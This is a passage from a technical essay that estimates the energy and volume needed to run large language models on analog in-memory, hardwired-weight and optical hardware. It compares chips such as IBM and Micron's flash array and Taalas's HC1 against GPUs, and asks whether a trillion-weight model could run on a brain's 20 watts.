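These ratios cover only multiplication by stored weights. They leave out attention and the roughly 200 W that each graphics card draws just to stay on. Including that idle power would widen the gap for a single user. The bottom rows probably overstate how well the flash chip compares, because NVIDIA's peak rating implies 0.44 pJ per MAC instead of 1 pJ. The advantage of in-memory computing is therefore large for a robot or a laptop with one user and small or absent for a busy data centre.

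The best comparison based on measured chips gives a smaller factor. Ambrogio and colleagues calculate that their phase-change system would process 14 times as much speech per joule as the most efficient entry in MLPerf, a standard set of benchmarks. However, the analog system got 9.3% of words wrong, compared with 7.5% for the original software, which put it above the 8.4% limit they set for matching the software.

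Projections are more optimistic. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that predict 40 to 140 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's A100 for models small enough to fit on the arrays. The A100 dates from 2020, and newer processors are considerably more efficient.

### Chips from companies

Several companies are trying to sell in-memory chips, and the figures below are their own. SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, and TetraMem, an American start-up that works on resistive memory, report 21.3 TOPS/W for a joint test chip. That is about the same as the figure for the resistive chip in the table above, which suggests that the earlier result wasn't a fluke, but it has the same limitations as any test-chip figure.

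TetraMem aims for its MLX300 chip to hold 64 million 4-bit weights, which would be enough for speech recognition or simple image processing. A language model with a billion weights would need 16 of these chips, and the trillion-weight model would need more than 15,000.

EnCharge AI advertises 200 TOPS at 8.25 W for its EN100, or about 24 TOPS/W. This figure describes peak arithmetic. EnCharge's arrays use static RAM. At the density of the static RAM chip in the table, a billion weights would cover more than 70 square centimetres, so a language model's weights would have to come from separate memory. To keep the EN100 fully busy while using each weight only once, that memory would have to deliver 100 trillion weights a second. With 8-bit weights, this is more than twelve times as fast as a B200 reads its memory. The chip can come closer to 200 TOPS when it processes a long prompt or analyses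 images, because it then uses each weight many times.

### Language models on real chips

The language models that have run on analog hardware are tiny by current standards. One of the larger examples is ALBERT, a Transformer that classifies text and answers questions about it. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* reports running it on a single phase-change chip. ALBERT's 12 layers share the same weights, so the chip had to store only 7.1 million weights, in 28.3 million cells.

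Across seven language tests, average accuracy was 1.8% below that of the software version. Training the model to tolerate the chip's errors raised accuracy by 4.4%, so without it the loss would have been more than three times as large. Drift lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, but recalibrating the chip reduced that loss to less than 1%.

Ambrogio and colleagues' speech network is six times as large, and it ran with its original weights. It contains a small language model of sorts, because it predicts each letter partly from the letters before it. The team processed the most sensitive layer, which has only about 15,000 weights, digitally. After a week without recalibration, the share of wrong words had risen by only 0.4 percentage points.

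The researchers ran the five chips one at a time, however, rather than as one machine. They put all 2,513 recordings through the first chip, saved the results, fed them into the second chip, and so on. They measured power on each chip and used a simulation to estimate how fast a combined system would be. Only a much smaller network, which recognises 12 categories of spoken words, ran from start to finish on a single chip. Its accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 86.8% in software.

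### Larger models in simulation

Evidence about models with billions of weights comes from simulations of analog errors. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to tolerate such errors. The trained models performed about as well as ordinary versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, while models without this training did worse. The trained models also run well on low-precision digital hardware, so the training is useful even without analog chips.

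A method that needs fewer resources trains only a small set of added weights. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) simulated this method with 7-bit inputs and 2% random noise, and scored the models on how closely their answers to factual questions matched the correct ones.

| | Noisy inputs, no correction | Noisy inputs, corrected | Perfect inputs |
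|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.5 | 43.6 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.2 | 25.2 | 30.9 |

The correction rescales the inputs so that a few very large values no longer drown out the rest, and sends the most extreme ones through a more precise path. The larger model recovers more of its score, but the comparison is misleading because the simulation put a smaller share of that model on analog arrays. It included part of the attention mechanism in all 16 layers of the smaller model, but only in the first six layers of Llama-3-8B. Those parts hold about 3% of Llama-3-8B's weights, so a result for an "8-billion-weight model on analog hardware" can describe a model that is almost entirely digital.

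Mixtures of experts suit stacked memory. The flash chip can use only one layer of an array at a time, so a dense model must go through every layer for each token, while a mixture of experts needs only the layers that hold the chosen experts. Researchers at IBM and Micron simulated this arrangement before they built the flash chip. According to fmread's *Efficient Scaling of Large Language Models with Mixture of Experts*, a summary of their 2025 paper, the time per answer hardly changed as they added experts but rose considerably when they enlarged a dense model. The simulated hardware had six times the throughput of an A100 and about 1,000 times its energy efficiency.

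That factor of 1,000 is projected from an abstract hardware model and is about 70 times the gain that Ambrogio and colleagues calculated from measured chips. Noise may also affect some experts more than others. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) proposes running the most sensitive experts on digital hardware and the rest on analog arrays, without retraining. This would protect accuracy, but the digital experts' weights would again have to be moved to a processor.

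### Attention in memory

None of these designs solves the problem of attention, which needs memory that the machine can rewrite for every token. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) proposes storing the key-value cache in gain cells. A gain cell holds a value as charge on a capacitor, and a transistor turns that charge into a current without draining it. The cells are quick to write and don't wear out easily, but they lose their charge within milliseconds. Versions made from other materials can keep it for seconds.

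The design uses two arrays for each part of the attention calculation. The first compares the new token with each of the last 1,024 tokens. A circuit turns each current from this array into a pulse whose length shows how relevant that earlier token is. The pulses go into the second array, which combines the information stored about those tokens. A counter then produces the digital result. Because the signal stays analog between the two arrays, the design avoids one set of converters that use a lot of power.

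Leroux and colleagues simulated the circuits and drew up a chip layout, but didn't build the chip. In their design, one of the 12 parallel attention units in a layer of GPT-2 would take 65 nanoseconds and use 6.1 nanojoules per token. About two thirds of that energy would go to digital control. They estimate that for the same work, an H100 takes 100 times as long and uses 70,000 times as much energy.

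The energy ratio reflects the small size of the task more than the energy needed to move data. It implies that the H100 uses about 5 millijoules for all 12 units. The cache they read is only about 3 MB, which should take about 0.6 millijoules to fetch at the 190 pJ per byte fitted for a GB300. Most of the rest is probably the energy that a 700 W processor draws during the 6.5 microseconds it spends on a job far too small to use it fully. Counting only the energy to fetch the cache, the advantage would still be about 8,000-fold, part of which comes from storing each number with 3 bits instead of 16.

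The design also requires existing models to be retrained. Each layer ignores tokens more than 1,024 places back and weighs tokens against each other with a simpler function than usual, which a circuit can compute. A retrained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, averaged 41.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0% for the public version. A retrained GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 51.7%, compared with 55.1% for the public version. Leroux and colleagues attribute the larger gap to less training, because an ordinary GPT-2-XL they trained in the same way scored 50.2%.

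Eliminating the energy used by attention would save little in a model this small. With 1,024 tokens of text, GPT-2's cache makes up only about an eighth of the bytes a processor reads for each token, and the weights make up the rest. The saving would matter much more for long texts, where the cache can be larger than the weights, but a longer window would need proportionally more gain cells.

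## Must the weights be changeable?

A machine that only runs a finished model doesn't need to change its weights, so a manufacturer can build them permanently into the chip. This saves space and energy, but every new model needs a new chip. A machine that learns, as a brain does, has to keep adjusting its weights, and in-memory hardware is much worse at writing weights than at using them.

### What fixed weights save

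Read-only memory (ROM) stores each bit in the layout of the circuit, for example by whether a transistor is connected to a wire or not. It needs one transistor per bit instead of the six that static RAM needs, according to *TOM* (2026), which proposes a read-only chip for small devices. The difference can be larger for in-memory computing. Wright and colleagues cite a comparison in which rewritable cells are more than ten times the size of read-only ones.

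Rewritable memory also needs circuits to bring in new data, switch between reading and writing, and, for many non-volatile cells, supply a higher voltage for writing. Without these circuits, the weights sit closer together, so signals need less time and energy to travel along the shorter wires.

Fixed weights also simplify the arithmetic. A general multiplier has to work for any weight, but a circuit that always multiplies by 5 only has to shift the input two binary places, which multiplies it by 4, and add the input once more. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) reports that such circuits take up 4.85 times less area per MAC.

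*From LLM to Silicon* (2026) estimates that reading a bit takes about 0.5 pJ from ROM on the chip and 20 pJ from separate memory chips, or 4 and 160 pJ per byte. However, the energy measured on the H200 was only 55 pJ per byte, so the saving is probably closer to 14-fold than 40-fold.

### A language model built into a chip

The Toronto company Taalas has built a chip of this kind, the HC1. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 mm², or fewer than seven transistors per weight, including those for arithmetic and the cache. It stores about 10 million weights per square millimetre, twice as many as IBM and Micron's flash chip. At this density, a trillion weights would fill about 125 chips.

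The speeds and power figures below come from *From LLM to Silicon*. The last column divides one by the other.

| | Tokens per second for one user | Power | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 230 | 700 W | 3.0 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 353 | 1,000 W | 2.8 |
| Cerebras | 1,981 | 15,000 W (estimated) | 7.6 |
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | 250 W | 0.015 |

The HC1's power draw is the least certain figure here. Taalas lists a 2.5 kW server, which is consistent with ten chips at 250 W each. If the whole server were needed to reach this speed, each token would take 0.15 J. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that the company has also claimed the HC1 is 73 times as fast as an H200 and uses a tenth of the power. The speed agrees with the table, but the power does not, because 250 W is more than a third of the H200's 700 W.

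The table also assigns each graphics processor's full power to one user. Niu and colleagues measured 0.32 J per token for a 7-billion-weight model on a GH200 that handled 12 requests at once. The HC1 would use about a twentieth of that energy per token at 250 W, but half of it if it needed the whole server's power.

Even the lower figure works out to 1.8 pJ per MAC, nearly four times the flash chip's 0.48 pJ, though the HC1's figure covers everything it does to produce a token. The HC1 is efficient mainly because it doesn't have to fetch weights from other chips.

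The speed comes with some loss of quality. Taalas co-founder Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which makes its answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a graphics processor. Bajic also acknowledges that the model is far from the leading edge.

He announced a second-generation chip, the HC2, with standard 4-bit weights and higher density, and planned to use it for a leading model by winter. CBINEWS says the HC2 is aimed at models of about 20 billion weights, so a much larger model would have to be split across many chips. *Taalas HC1* mentions a simulation in which a group of chips ran the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 at about 12,000 tokens a second per user. At 20 billion weights per chip, that model would need 34 chips.

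AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of it conditional (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD plans to sell systems that combine Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors.

### Storing weights in the wiring

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a machine for a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The model is a mixture of experts with about 120 billion 4-bit weights.

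Giving every weight its own multiplying circuit would take 176,000 mm² of silicon, spread over more than 200 different chips. Each chip would need its own set of photomasks, the stencils used to print a circuit onto silicon. Liu and colleagues estimate that the masks alone would cost $6 billion.

Their solution relies on the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. Inputs that share a weight can be added first and multiplied once:

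3a + 3b + 3c = 3 × (a + b + c)

Each artificial neuron on the chip has 16 regions, one for each possible weight. Wires carry each of the neuron's 2,880 inputs to the region for that input's weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by that weight, so the neuron needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, so most of the adding is just counting ones.

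The weights are stored only in how the wires are routed, so the machine's 16 chips can have identical transistors and lower layers of wiring. They share 60 of the 70 masks, which lowers the estimated cost of the first machine to $184 million. Taalas uses a similar approach, changing only two of more than 100 chip layers for each new model.

Liu and colleagues predict that the machine would generate 249,960 tokens a second on 6.9 kW, or 0.028 J per token. They measured 45 tokens a second on an H100 server drawing 1.3 kW, or 29 J per token. The predicted gain in energy efficiency is 1,047-fold.

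The chips haven't been manufactured. The prediction comes from a detailed circuit layout, checked with standard design software, and a simulation of how the chips would work together. It assumes the machine processes 216 texts at once. A single user would get about 1,160 tokens a second.

The H100 result looks too low to be a fair baseline. The model uses only 4 of its 128 experts for each token, or roughly 5 billion weights including the shared parts. At 4 bits each, those weights take up 2.5 GB, which an H100 could read more than 1,000 times a second. If the H100 server reached 1,000 tokens a second on the same power, the gain would be 47-fold.

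The cost comparison depends on the same baseline. Liu and colleagues compare a hardwired rack of eight machines, costing $186 million over three years, with 10,000 H100s costing $530 million. If each H100 produced 1,000 tokens a second, 2,000 of them would match the rack for about $106 million. The rack would then cost more unless the manufacturer spread the design cost over more copies.

The circuits that hold the weights and multiply by them would use only a quarter of each chip's power:

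| Part of the chip | Power |
|---|---|
| On-chip memory, mainly for the key-value cache | 86 W |
| Hardwired weights and their arithmetic | 77 W |
| Connection to external memory | 63 W |
| Links to the other chips | 50 W |
| Attention and other calculations | 33 W |

Once fetching weights takes no energy, most of the remaining energy goes to the cache and the traffic between chips. Wright and colleagues make the same point about the HC1. Fixing the weights does not remove the data that a model creates as it processes a text.

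### Computing with light in glass

Wright and colleagues therefore propose going further and letting a physical process carry out most or all of the network's calculation, in a device they call a physical foundation model. Their main example is a glass fibre with a microscopic internal pattern. Each weight is a small change in how strongly the glass bends light, in a volume of about one cubic micrometre. A trillion weights would fit in one cubic centimetre of glass, stretched into a fibre one millimetre across and one metre long.

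A pulse of light would carry about 10,000 input values into one end of the glass, the pattern in the glass would mix them as the light passed through, and detectors would read the result at the other end. The pulse would have to be intense enough for the glass to respond non-linearly, because a network whose layers only multiply and add can do no more than a single layer.

| Weights | Fibre, energy per pass | Digital arithmetic, energy per pass |
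|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 100 µJ | 1 J |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 mJ | 1,000 J |
| 10¹⁸ | 10 mJ | 1,000,000 J |

The fibre's energy grows only with the cube root of the number of weights, because most of the energy goes into making the pulse and almost none is used as light passes through the pattern. The digital column assumes 1 pJ per weight and excludes memory. The six-card machine uses about 150 J per token for one user, so the fibre, if it worked, would have an even larger advantage than the table shows.

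Almost none of this exists. Wright and colleagues describe their figures for the surrounding equipment as rough guesses that could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The light source, modulators and detectors would probably make the device too large to carry. The estimate also assumes that very little light escapes. Designers would have to find a pattern that performs a useful calculation, but simulating light in a trillion small volumes of glass takes far more computation than simulating a matrix multiplication. Generating language also requires memory, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

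A large crossbar with fixed resistors might seem easier to build, but Wright and colleagues doubt that it would scale. Depending on their assumptions about the wires, the energy for a crossbar with N rows and N columns grew anywhere from N to N⁴. They think N⁴ is the most likely for very large arrays. A simple calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. If each cell adds a current I to its column, the wire carries I, then 2I, and so on up to N × I. The heat lost in each stretch of wire is proportional to the current squared, so for N columns

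wire loss ≈ (resistance of one stretch) × I² × N⁴ ÷ 3

The cells in an N × N array use power in proportion to N². With the resistance and currents from the earlier wiring example, the wires waste about 1% as much power as the cells use in a 64 × 64 array and 22% as much in a 256 × 256 array. In a 1,024 × 1,024 array, the wires would waste 3.5 times as much power as the cells use, if every cell still received its full current. Smaller arrays avoid most of this loss but need more converters.

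### Keeping a fixed model up to date

A chip with fixed weights goes out of date when its model does. Companies release new models about once a year, and Wright and colleagues suggest manufacturing new hardware at the same pace. Bajic says it takes two months from receiving a new model to having it in silicon. For the hardwired gpt-oss machine, Liu and colleagues estimate that each update would cost $44.3 million, including $37 million for masks. That is a lot for one data centre, but if a model were sold in a million devices, new masks would add only $37 to the cost of each.

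The owner of a graphics processor can get better algorithms by downloading a new model. If run-time efficiency improves at the rates given earlier, 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year, those downloads would offset a 20-fold hardware advantage in about three to five years. A chip with fixed weights therefore stays well ahead on energy if it is replaced every year, but probably not if it is kept for five.

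Yearly replacement also creates waste. Wright and colleagues note that a device made almost entirely of glass or one metal might be easy to melt down and recycle. They also note that analog parts could wear out sooner than digital ones. Liu and colleagues estimate that two yearly updates would raise their rack's three-year emissions only from 780 to 794 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Small rewritable additions can adapt a fixed model without replacing it. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original table of weights W alone and adds the result of two much thinner tables, A and B:

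output = W × input + B × (A × input)

A table with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights. An adapter whose tables A and B are each 16 numbers wide has 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% as many. The chip can keep these in ordinary rewritable memory, and the HC1 supports such adapters. *BitROM* (2025) describes earlier designs that combine read-only weights with static RAM for the same purpose, though most work on read-only in-memory chips has been on image recognition.

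Adapters work well for teaching a model a specialised task or a style of answering, but they are unlikely to make an old 8-billion-weight model equivalent to a new one. The prompt can also supply new facts to a fixed model, but this makes the cache longer.

### Why learning is harder than running

Each step of training has four parts. The model processes some text, the errors in its predictions pass backwards through the layers, the machine calculates how each weight contributed to the errors (the gradient), and it changes every weight slightly to reduce the errors. A crossbar handles the first two parts well because the same cells can multiply in either direction, but it has much more trouble making the small changes to the weights.

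*Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an electrical pulse changes a cell's conductance by at least some minimum amount, and training often needs much smaller changes. Suppose a cell has 1,000 steps between its lowest and highest values, and each training step requires a change of a hundred-thousandth of that range. The machine has to add up 100 of these changes before it can send one pulse.

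The cells also respond unevenly. A pulse that raises the conductance may have a larger effect than one that lowers it, and both effects depend on the cell's current state. If an upward pulse moves a cell by 1.2 steps and a downward one by 0.8, ten of each leave the cell four steps too high instead of back where it started. Checking every write would catch this error, but the extra reads and pulses take time and energy. Training introduces new errors of this kind at every step, whereas running a finished model introduces none after the cells are programmed.

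Repeated writing also wears cells out. The table below applies the endurance figures given earlier to a machine that rewrites each cell once a second.

| Memory | Writes before wearing out | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | 10⁴ | 3 hours |
| Commercial resistive memory | 10⁶ | 12 days |
| Phase-change memory | 10⁸ to 10⁹ | 3 to 30 years |

Magnetic memory lasts far longer, but each cell holds only one bit. Collecting small changes before writing them extends the life of any of these cells.

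The energy used for writing depends on how often the machine learns. Rewriting all trillion weights in phase-change memory takes 80 J. A training run that did this a million times would use 22 kWh for writing, a negligible share of the run's total energy. A machine that rewrote all its weights after every token, 40 times a second, would use 3,200 W for writing. Resistive memory takes less energy to write and would reduce this to 16 W, which is still most of the power a brain uses.

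### Training on analog hardware

According to Wu and colleagues, most studies of training on in-memory hardware have used networks with at most a few million weights. The studies that used tens of millions either only fine-tuned an existing model or assumed that the memory cells could be set precisely.

Wu and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 123.6 million weights in simulation, basing the cells' behaviour on measurements of real devices. Their analog models had a higher loss than digital ones at every size. As the models grew, however, the analog loss fell almost as quickly as the digital loss, in proportion to (weights)^−0.231 rather than (weights)^−0.238. The fits cover only five sizes, and the largest model has about one eight-thousandth as many weights as the trillion-weight model.

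Their design calculates gradients in digital circuits because the calculation needs high precision. If one training example contributes a change of +10.0 and another −9.9, the correct total is 0.1, and rounding either number can easily erase that difference. In a digital test on a small Transformer, storing the weights or the layers' outputs in 8 bits did almost no harm, but storing the gradients in 8 bits badly disrupted training.

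This limits how much energy the arrays can save. Training takes six operations per weight for each token, two each for the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient. Even if the arrays did the forward and backward passes using no energy, the gradient, a third of the arithmetic, would still be computed digitally. The machine also needs a precise digital record of the weight changes it has not yet written to the arrays. At 16 bits per weight, this record would take 2 TB for a trillion-weight model, more than the memory of ten B200 cards.

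Another approach uses the physics of the circuit more fully. Ordinary training follows the slope of the error, while second-order training also uses its curvature and so needs fewer steps. Using the curvature requires solving a large set of equations, which is slow on a digital computer, but a crossbar connected to amplifiers in a feedback loop settles directly into the solution. Ulmann and colleagues describe work from late 2025 that used such circuits for second-order training and took substantially less time than a purely digital method. When the solution is sensitive to small changes in the equations, small conductance errors in the circuit cause large errors in the answer, so the answer needs further rounds of correction to be accurate.

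Equilibrium propagation trains a circuit without passing errors backwards. The circuit settles first with its outputs free, then again with them pushed slightly towards the right answer. The machine adjusts each weight using the difference between the voltages across its cell in the two states. Each adjustment needs only information local to the cell, and the learning accounts for the particular circuit's flaws.

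### Energy for learning

At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in its first 20 years. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took 30.84 million H100 processor-hours in 2024. At 700 W per processor, that is about 22,000 MWh, or about what 6,200 brains use in 20 years. The comparison is rough because the brain figure covers everything the brain did in that time, including learning, but not the evolution that shaped it. The training figure leaves out cooling and earlier experiments.

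Training the 8-billion-weight version in the HC1 took 1.46 million processor-hours and about 1,000 MWh. A 20-watt machine would need 5,800 years to use that much energy. Wu and colleagues cite studies that found in-memory hardware tens or even hundreds of times as efficient as digital hardware, but a hundredfold gain would still leave 58 years of training. A brain-sized machine would have to learn from far less data, as people do, or start with weights trained elsewhere.

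Digital models have the great advantage that they can start with existing weights. Once Meta has trained a model, anyone can copy it, so the 22,000 MWh used for training comes to 22 kWh each when spread over a million copies. Brains can't copy what they know, so a million of them use 3.5 million MWh by the age of 20, or 3,500 kWh each.

Analog hardware could lose some of this advantage, because weights that suit the flaws of one chip may work badly on another. Geoffrey Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because what a chip has learned is lost when the chip fails. Wright and colleagues report his argument that it may be the only way to run a trillion-weight network on a few watts. But training a million chips separately, each with as much energy as Meta used for training, would take about 80% of the world's yearly electricity. Wright and colleagues suggest making only a small fraction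 of each chip's weights adjustable. The main training would be done once for all the chips, and a short round of tuning could then correct for each chip's flaws.

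## Could a large model run in the volume and power of a brain?

A trillion-weight model stored in computing flash would probably fit in the volume of a brain, but it would run on about 20 W only if almost everything except the arithmetic used very little energy. At 40 tokens a second, the power estimates below range from 24 to 619 W, with a middle case of 91 W. The six-card machine draws 6,000 W at that speed.

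These figures come from a 40,000-fold scaling of the flash chip that IBM and Micron tested, not from an actual design. Nobody has yet joined even two such chips into a working machine.

### Volume

The chip holds 25 million weights on 5 mm² of circuits, or about 5 million weights per square millimetre. A trillion weights need 40,000 copies of these circuits and their flash, called units here:

10¹² weights ÷ (5 × 10⁶ weights per mm²) = 200,000 mm² = 0.2 m²

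Wright and colleagues assume that a flash chip is 0.05 mm thick. If the logic chip bonded to it is equally thin, each pair is 0.1 mm thick and the chips for the whole model take up 0.02 litres. At 1 mm per pair, which leaves some room for packaging, they take up 0.2 litres. Both volumes are well below the brain's 1.3 litres.

A machine with one weight for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need 20 m² of silicon, which would occupy 2 to 20 litres. That is larger than a brain, but circuits take up most of the area, and the flash cells that store the weights cover only 0.25 mm² of each 5 mm² unit. If the circuits added no area beyond that of the cells, 10¹⁴ weights would need 1 m², or 0.1 to 1 litre.

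Designers could get closer to that by stacking more flash above the same circuits. The test chip used 48 layers, while storage flash now has several hundred, according to *Dissecting and Re-architecting 3D NAND Flash PIM Arrays* (2025). Wright and colleagues put the best storage flash at 30 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, a chip that only stored a trillion 4-bit weights would need about 130 mm² for them, while computing with them in place takes about 1,500 times that area.

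### Power for the arithmetic

Each multiply-accumulate (MAC) on the flash chip takes 0.48 pJ, so one pass through a dense model takes

10¹² × 0.48 pJ = 0.48 J per token

On 20 W, the machine could generate about 42 tokens a second. Using each of 10¹⁴ weights once a second would take 48 W. Using each one 0.1 times a second, which matches the lower estimate of the brain's spike rate per synapse, would take 5 W.

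An ordinary processor serving one user needs far more than 0.48 J per token just to fetch the weights, even at 4 bits each. Fetching them takes 12 J with Ma and Patterson's estimate for the newest high-bandwidth memory, 28 J with the energy measured on the H200, and 60 J with the figure fitted to the GB300. At these energies, 20 W would allow between one token every three seconds and about 1.7 tokens a second.

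### Almost all of the machine has to be idle

A working unit draws 0.7 W, or 0.14 W per square millimetre. All 40,000 units working at once would draw 28 kW. Twenty watts can run only 29 of them at once, or 0.07%. Each working unit uses one of its 48 flash layers at a time, so at 20 W the machine uses about one weight in 67,000 at any moment.

Language models can work this way because they compute their layers in order. Suppose the model has 100 layers of equal size. Each layer fills 400 units, which together draw 280 W for the 17 microseconds the layer takes to compute. A full pass takes 1.7 milliseconds, and the machine can then idle for 22 milliseconds before the next token.

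That leaves plenty of time for slower, denser memory. *Dissecting and Re-architecting 3D NAND Flash PIM Arrays* describes arrays sized for operations of 2 microseconds, more than five times as long as a step on the IBM and Micron chip. The full pass would then take about 10 milliseconds, still fast enough for 40 tokens a second.

The brain's synapses are idle to a similar degree. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, a synapse receives a spike in only 0.01 to 0.1% of milliseconds. Like the flash machine, the brain stores far more weights than it has the power to use at once. But a dense model uses all its weights for every token, while the brain leaves most synapses unused in any given second. A mixture of experts is closer to the brain because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

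### What the arithmetic leaves out

**Idle leakage.** Transistors leak current whenever they have power, even when idle. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a brain-inspired processor designed for low idle power. The 102 mm² chip draws 235 milliwatts with its 152 cores asleep, or 75 milliwatts with them switched off. At the same power per unit area, 0.2 m² of these chips would draw 460 W with the cores asleep, or 147 W with them switched off.

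The flash machine has different circuits, made with another manufacturing process, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that leakage could easily exceed the power used for arithmetic. To stay near 20 W, the machine would have to cut the power to idle units almost completely and restore it 40 times a second. Non-volatile memory makes this possible because it keeps the weights without power.

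**The key-value cache** needs cells that the machine can rewrite constantly. *KVNAND* (2025) assumes that ordinary memory chips (DRAM) use 7 pJ to read a bit, or 56 pJ per byte. At 40 tokens a second, rereading a 1.5 GB cache for each token would take 3.4 W. With the older design in DeepSeek's first model, the cache for 13,000 tokens of text would be about 5 GB, and rereading it at the same rate would take 11 W. DeepSeek's newest design would need almost no memory or power for the cache.

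Ma and Patterson rule out flash for the cache because it wears out. *KVNAND* uses it anyway, partly because reading a bit inside the flash takes only 3 pJ. If each cell were written once every four minutes, as in the earlier 10,000-token cache, cells that survive 10,000 writes would last a month. Spreading the writes over 100 times as much flash would extend that to about eight years.

At each step, each of a unit's four arrays takes in 512 numbers and sends out 256. At one byte per number and 8 pJ per byte for each centimetre of wiring, this traffic between units adds about 2 W for every centimetre the numbers travel on average. Sharing inputs among the four arrays, as on the test chip, would roughly halve this power.

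**Losses in a complete system.** The speech-recognition system built from phase-change chips was about a third as efficient as one of its arrays at peak. If the flash machine's efficiency falls by the same proportion, its arithmetic would take 55 W instead of 19 W.

The flash chip's accuracy is equivalent to only 3- to 4-bit weights. Storing every weight twice and averaging the results would cut random errors by about 30% but double the area and energy. The machine also needs spare units to replace faulty ones. Narayanan and colleagues had to screen their bonded chips for faulty flash and broken connections before testing them.

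**Cooling.** A cube with the brain's volume has a surface area of about 0.07 m². Still air removes roughly 10 W per square metre for each degree of temperature difference, so at 20 W the surface would be about 28 °C warmer than the room. At 91 W it would be almost 130 °C warmer, and the machine would need fins or a fan. Ma and Patterson warn that stacked chips are hard to cool because they have little surface area for their volume. They suggest running the logic slowly and at low voltage, which a 20 W machine would have to do anyway.

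### Three totals

The table combines these factors for a dense trillion-weight model generating 40 tokens a second. The optimistic case assumes a complete machine matches the test chip's efficiency. The middle case includes the threefold system loss and 20% spare units. The pessimistic case adds a second copy of each weight to the middle case.

| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
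| Arithmetic in the flash units | 19 W | 55 W | 111 W |
| Traffic between units (1, 3 or 10 cm) | 2 W | 6 W | 19 W |
| Key-value cache (12 MB, 1.5 GB or 5 GB) | 0 W | 3 W | 11 W |
| Idle leakage (1%, 10% or 100% of SpiNNaker2's with cores off) | 1.5 W | 18 W | 354 W |
| Losses in the power supply (5%, 10% or 20%) | 1 W | 9 W | 124 W |
| **Total power** | **24 W** | **91 W** | **619 W** |
| Silicon | 0.2 m² | 0.24 m² | 0.48 m² |
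| Thickness of each bonded pair | 0.1 mm | 0.5 mm | 1 mm |
| **Volume with packaging and cooling** | **0.1 litres** | **0.6 litres** | **5 litres** |

The shares for leakage and supply losses are assumptions. So is the allowance for packaging and cooling, which multiplies the silicon's volume by 5, 5 and 10. Existing machines are packed far more loosely. The largest SpiNNaker2 machine has 35,000 chips, or about 3.6 m² of silicon, in eight racks. If each rack takes up 1.2 m³, 0.2 m² of silicon packed the same way would fill more than 500 litres. Racks leave room for air, cables and repairs, so a sealed device could be packed much more tightly, but it would need to be about 400 times tighter to match the brain's volume.

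The middle total works out to 2.3 pJ per weight used. Taalas's existing chip with a built-in language model uses about 1.8 pJ per weight, if its stated 250 W covers the whole job. That makes the middle case believable, although the Taalas chip can't be rewritten and runs a model less than a hundredth of the size.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the middle case alone.

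| Assumption | Better value | Worse value |
|---|---|---|
| System loss | None: 51 W | Twice as large: 153 W |
| Idle leakage, as a share of SpiNNaker2's | 1%: 73 W | 100%: 268 W |
| Average distance between units | 1 cm: 87 W | 10 cm: 106 W |
| Key-value cache | 12 MB: 87 W | 5 GB: 100 W |
| Speed | 3 tokens a second: 25 W | 100 tokens a second: 198 W |

Idle leakage is the most important hardware assumption, and nobody has measured it for a machine of this kind. The model's speed matters almost as much. At about the pace of speech, the middle case uses close to the brain's 20 W, mostly from leakage.

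Under the same assumptions, a machine with 10¹⁴ weights, as many as the brain has synapses, would need 210 W and 10 litres in the optimistic case and about 2,100 W and 60 litres in the middle case if it used each weight once a second. Both cases exceed the brain's power and volume. To match the brain, the machine's circuits would have to be smaller and leak much less.

### Combining the hardware with better algorithms

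The flash machine already avoids moving weights, so an algorithm that saves energy by moving fewer bytes may add little or nothing to its efficiency.

On any hardware, a model with the same ability but fewer weights needs less silicon, arithmetic and idle power. A mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic but still has to store all its weights, so it doesn't reduce the idle power from leakage. The table shows the effect of tenfold and hundredfold gains of each kind, using the middle case for the flash machine.

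| Kind of gain | Ordinary processors, 10-fold | Ordinary processors, 100-fold | Flash machine, 10-fold | Flash machine, 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 600 W | 60 W | 12 W | 5 W |
| Fewer weights used per token | 1,700 W | 1,250 W | 30 W | 24 W |

The figures for ordinary processors leave out the cache, which would add about 11 W. Those for a smaller model also assume a chip sized for that model instead of a full data-centre card.

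If the model were a tenth the size, the flash machine would use less power than a brain even in the middle case. Shrinking the model tenfold again would save only 7 W more, because most of the remaining power goes to the cache. To save much more than that, developers would have to shrink the cache too.

Other savings overlap with the hardware's:

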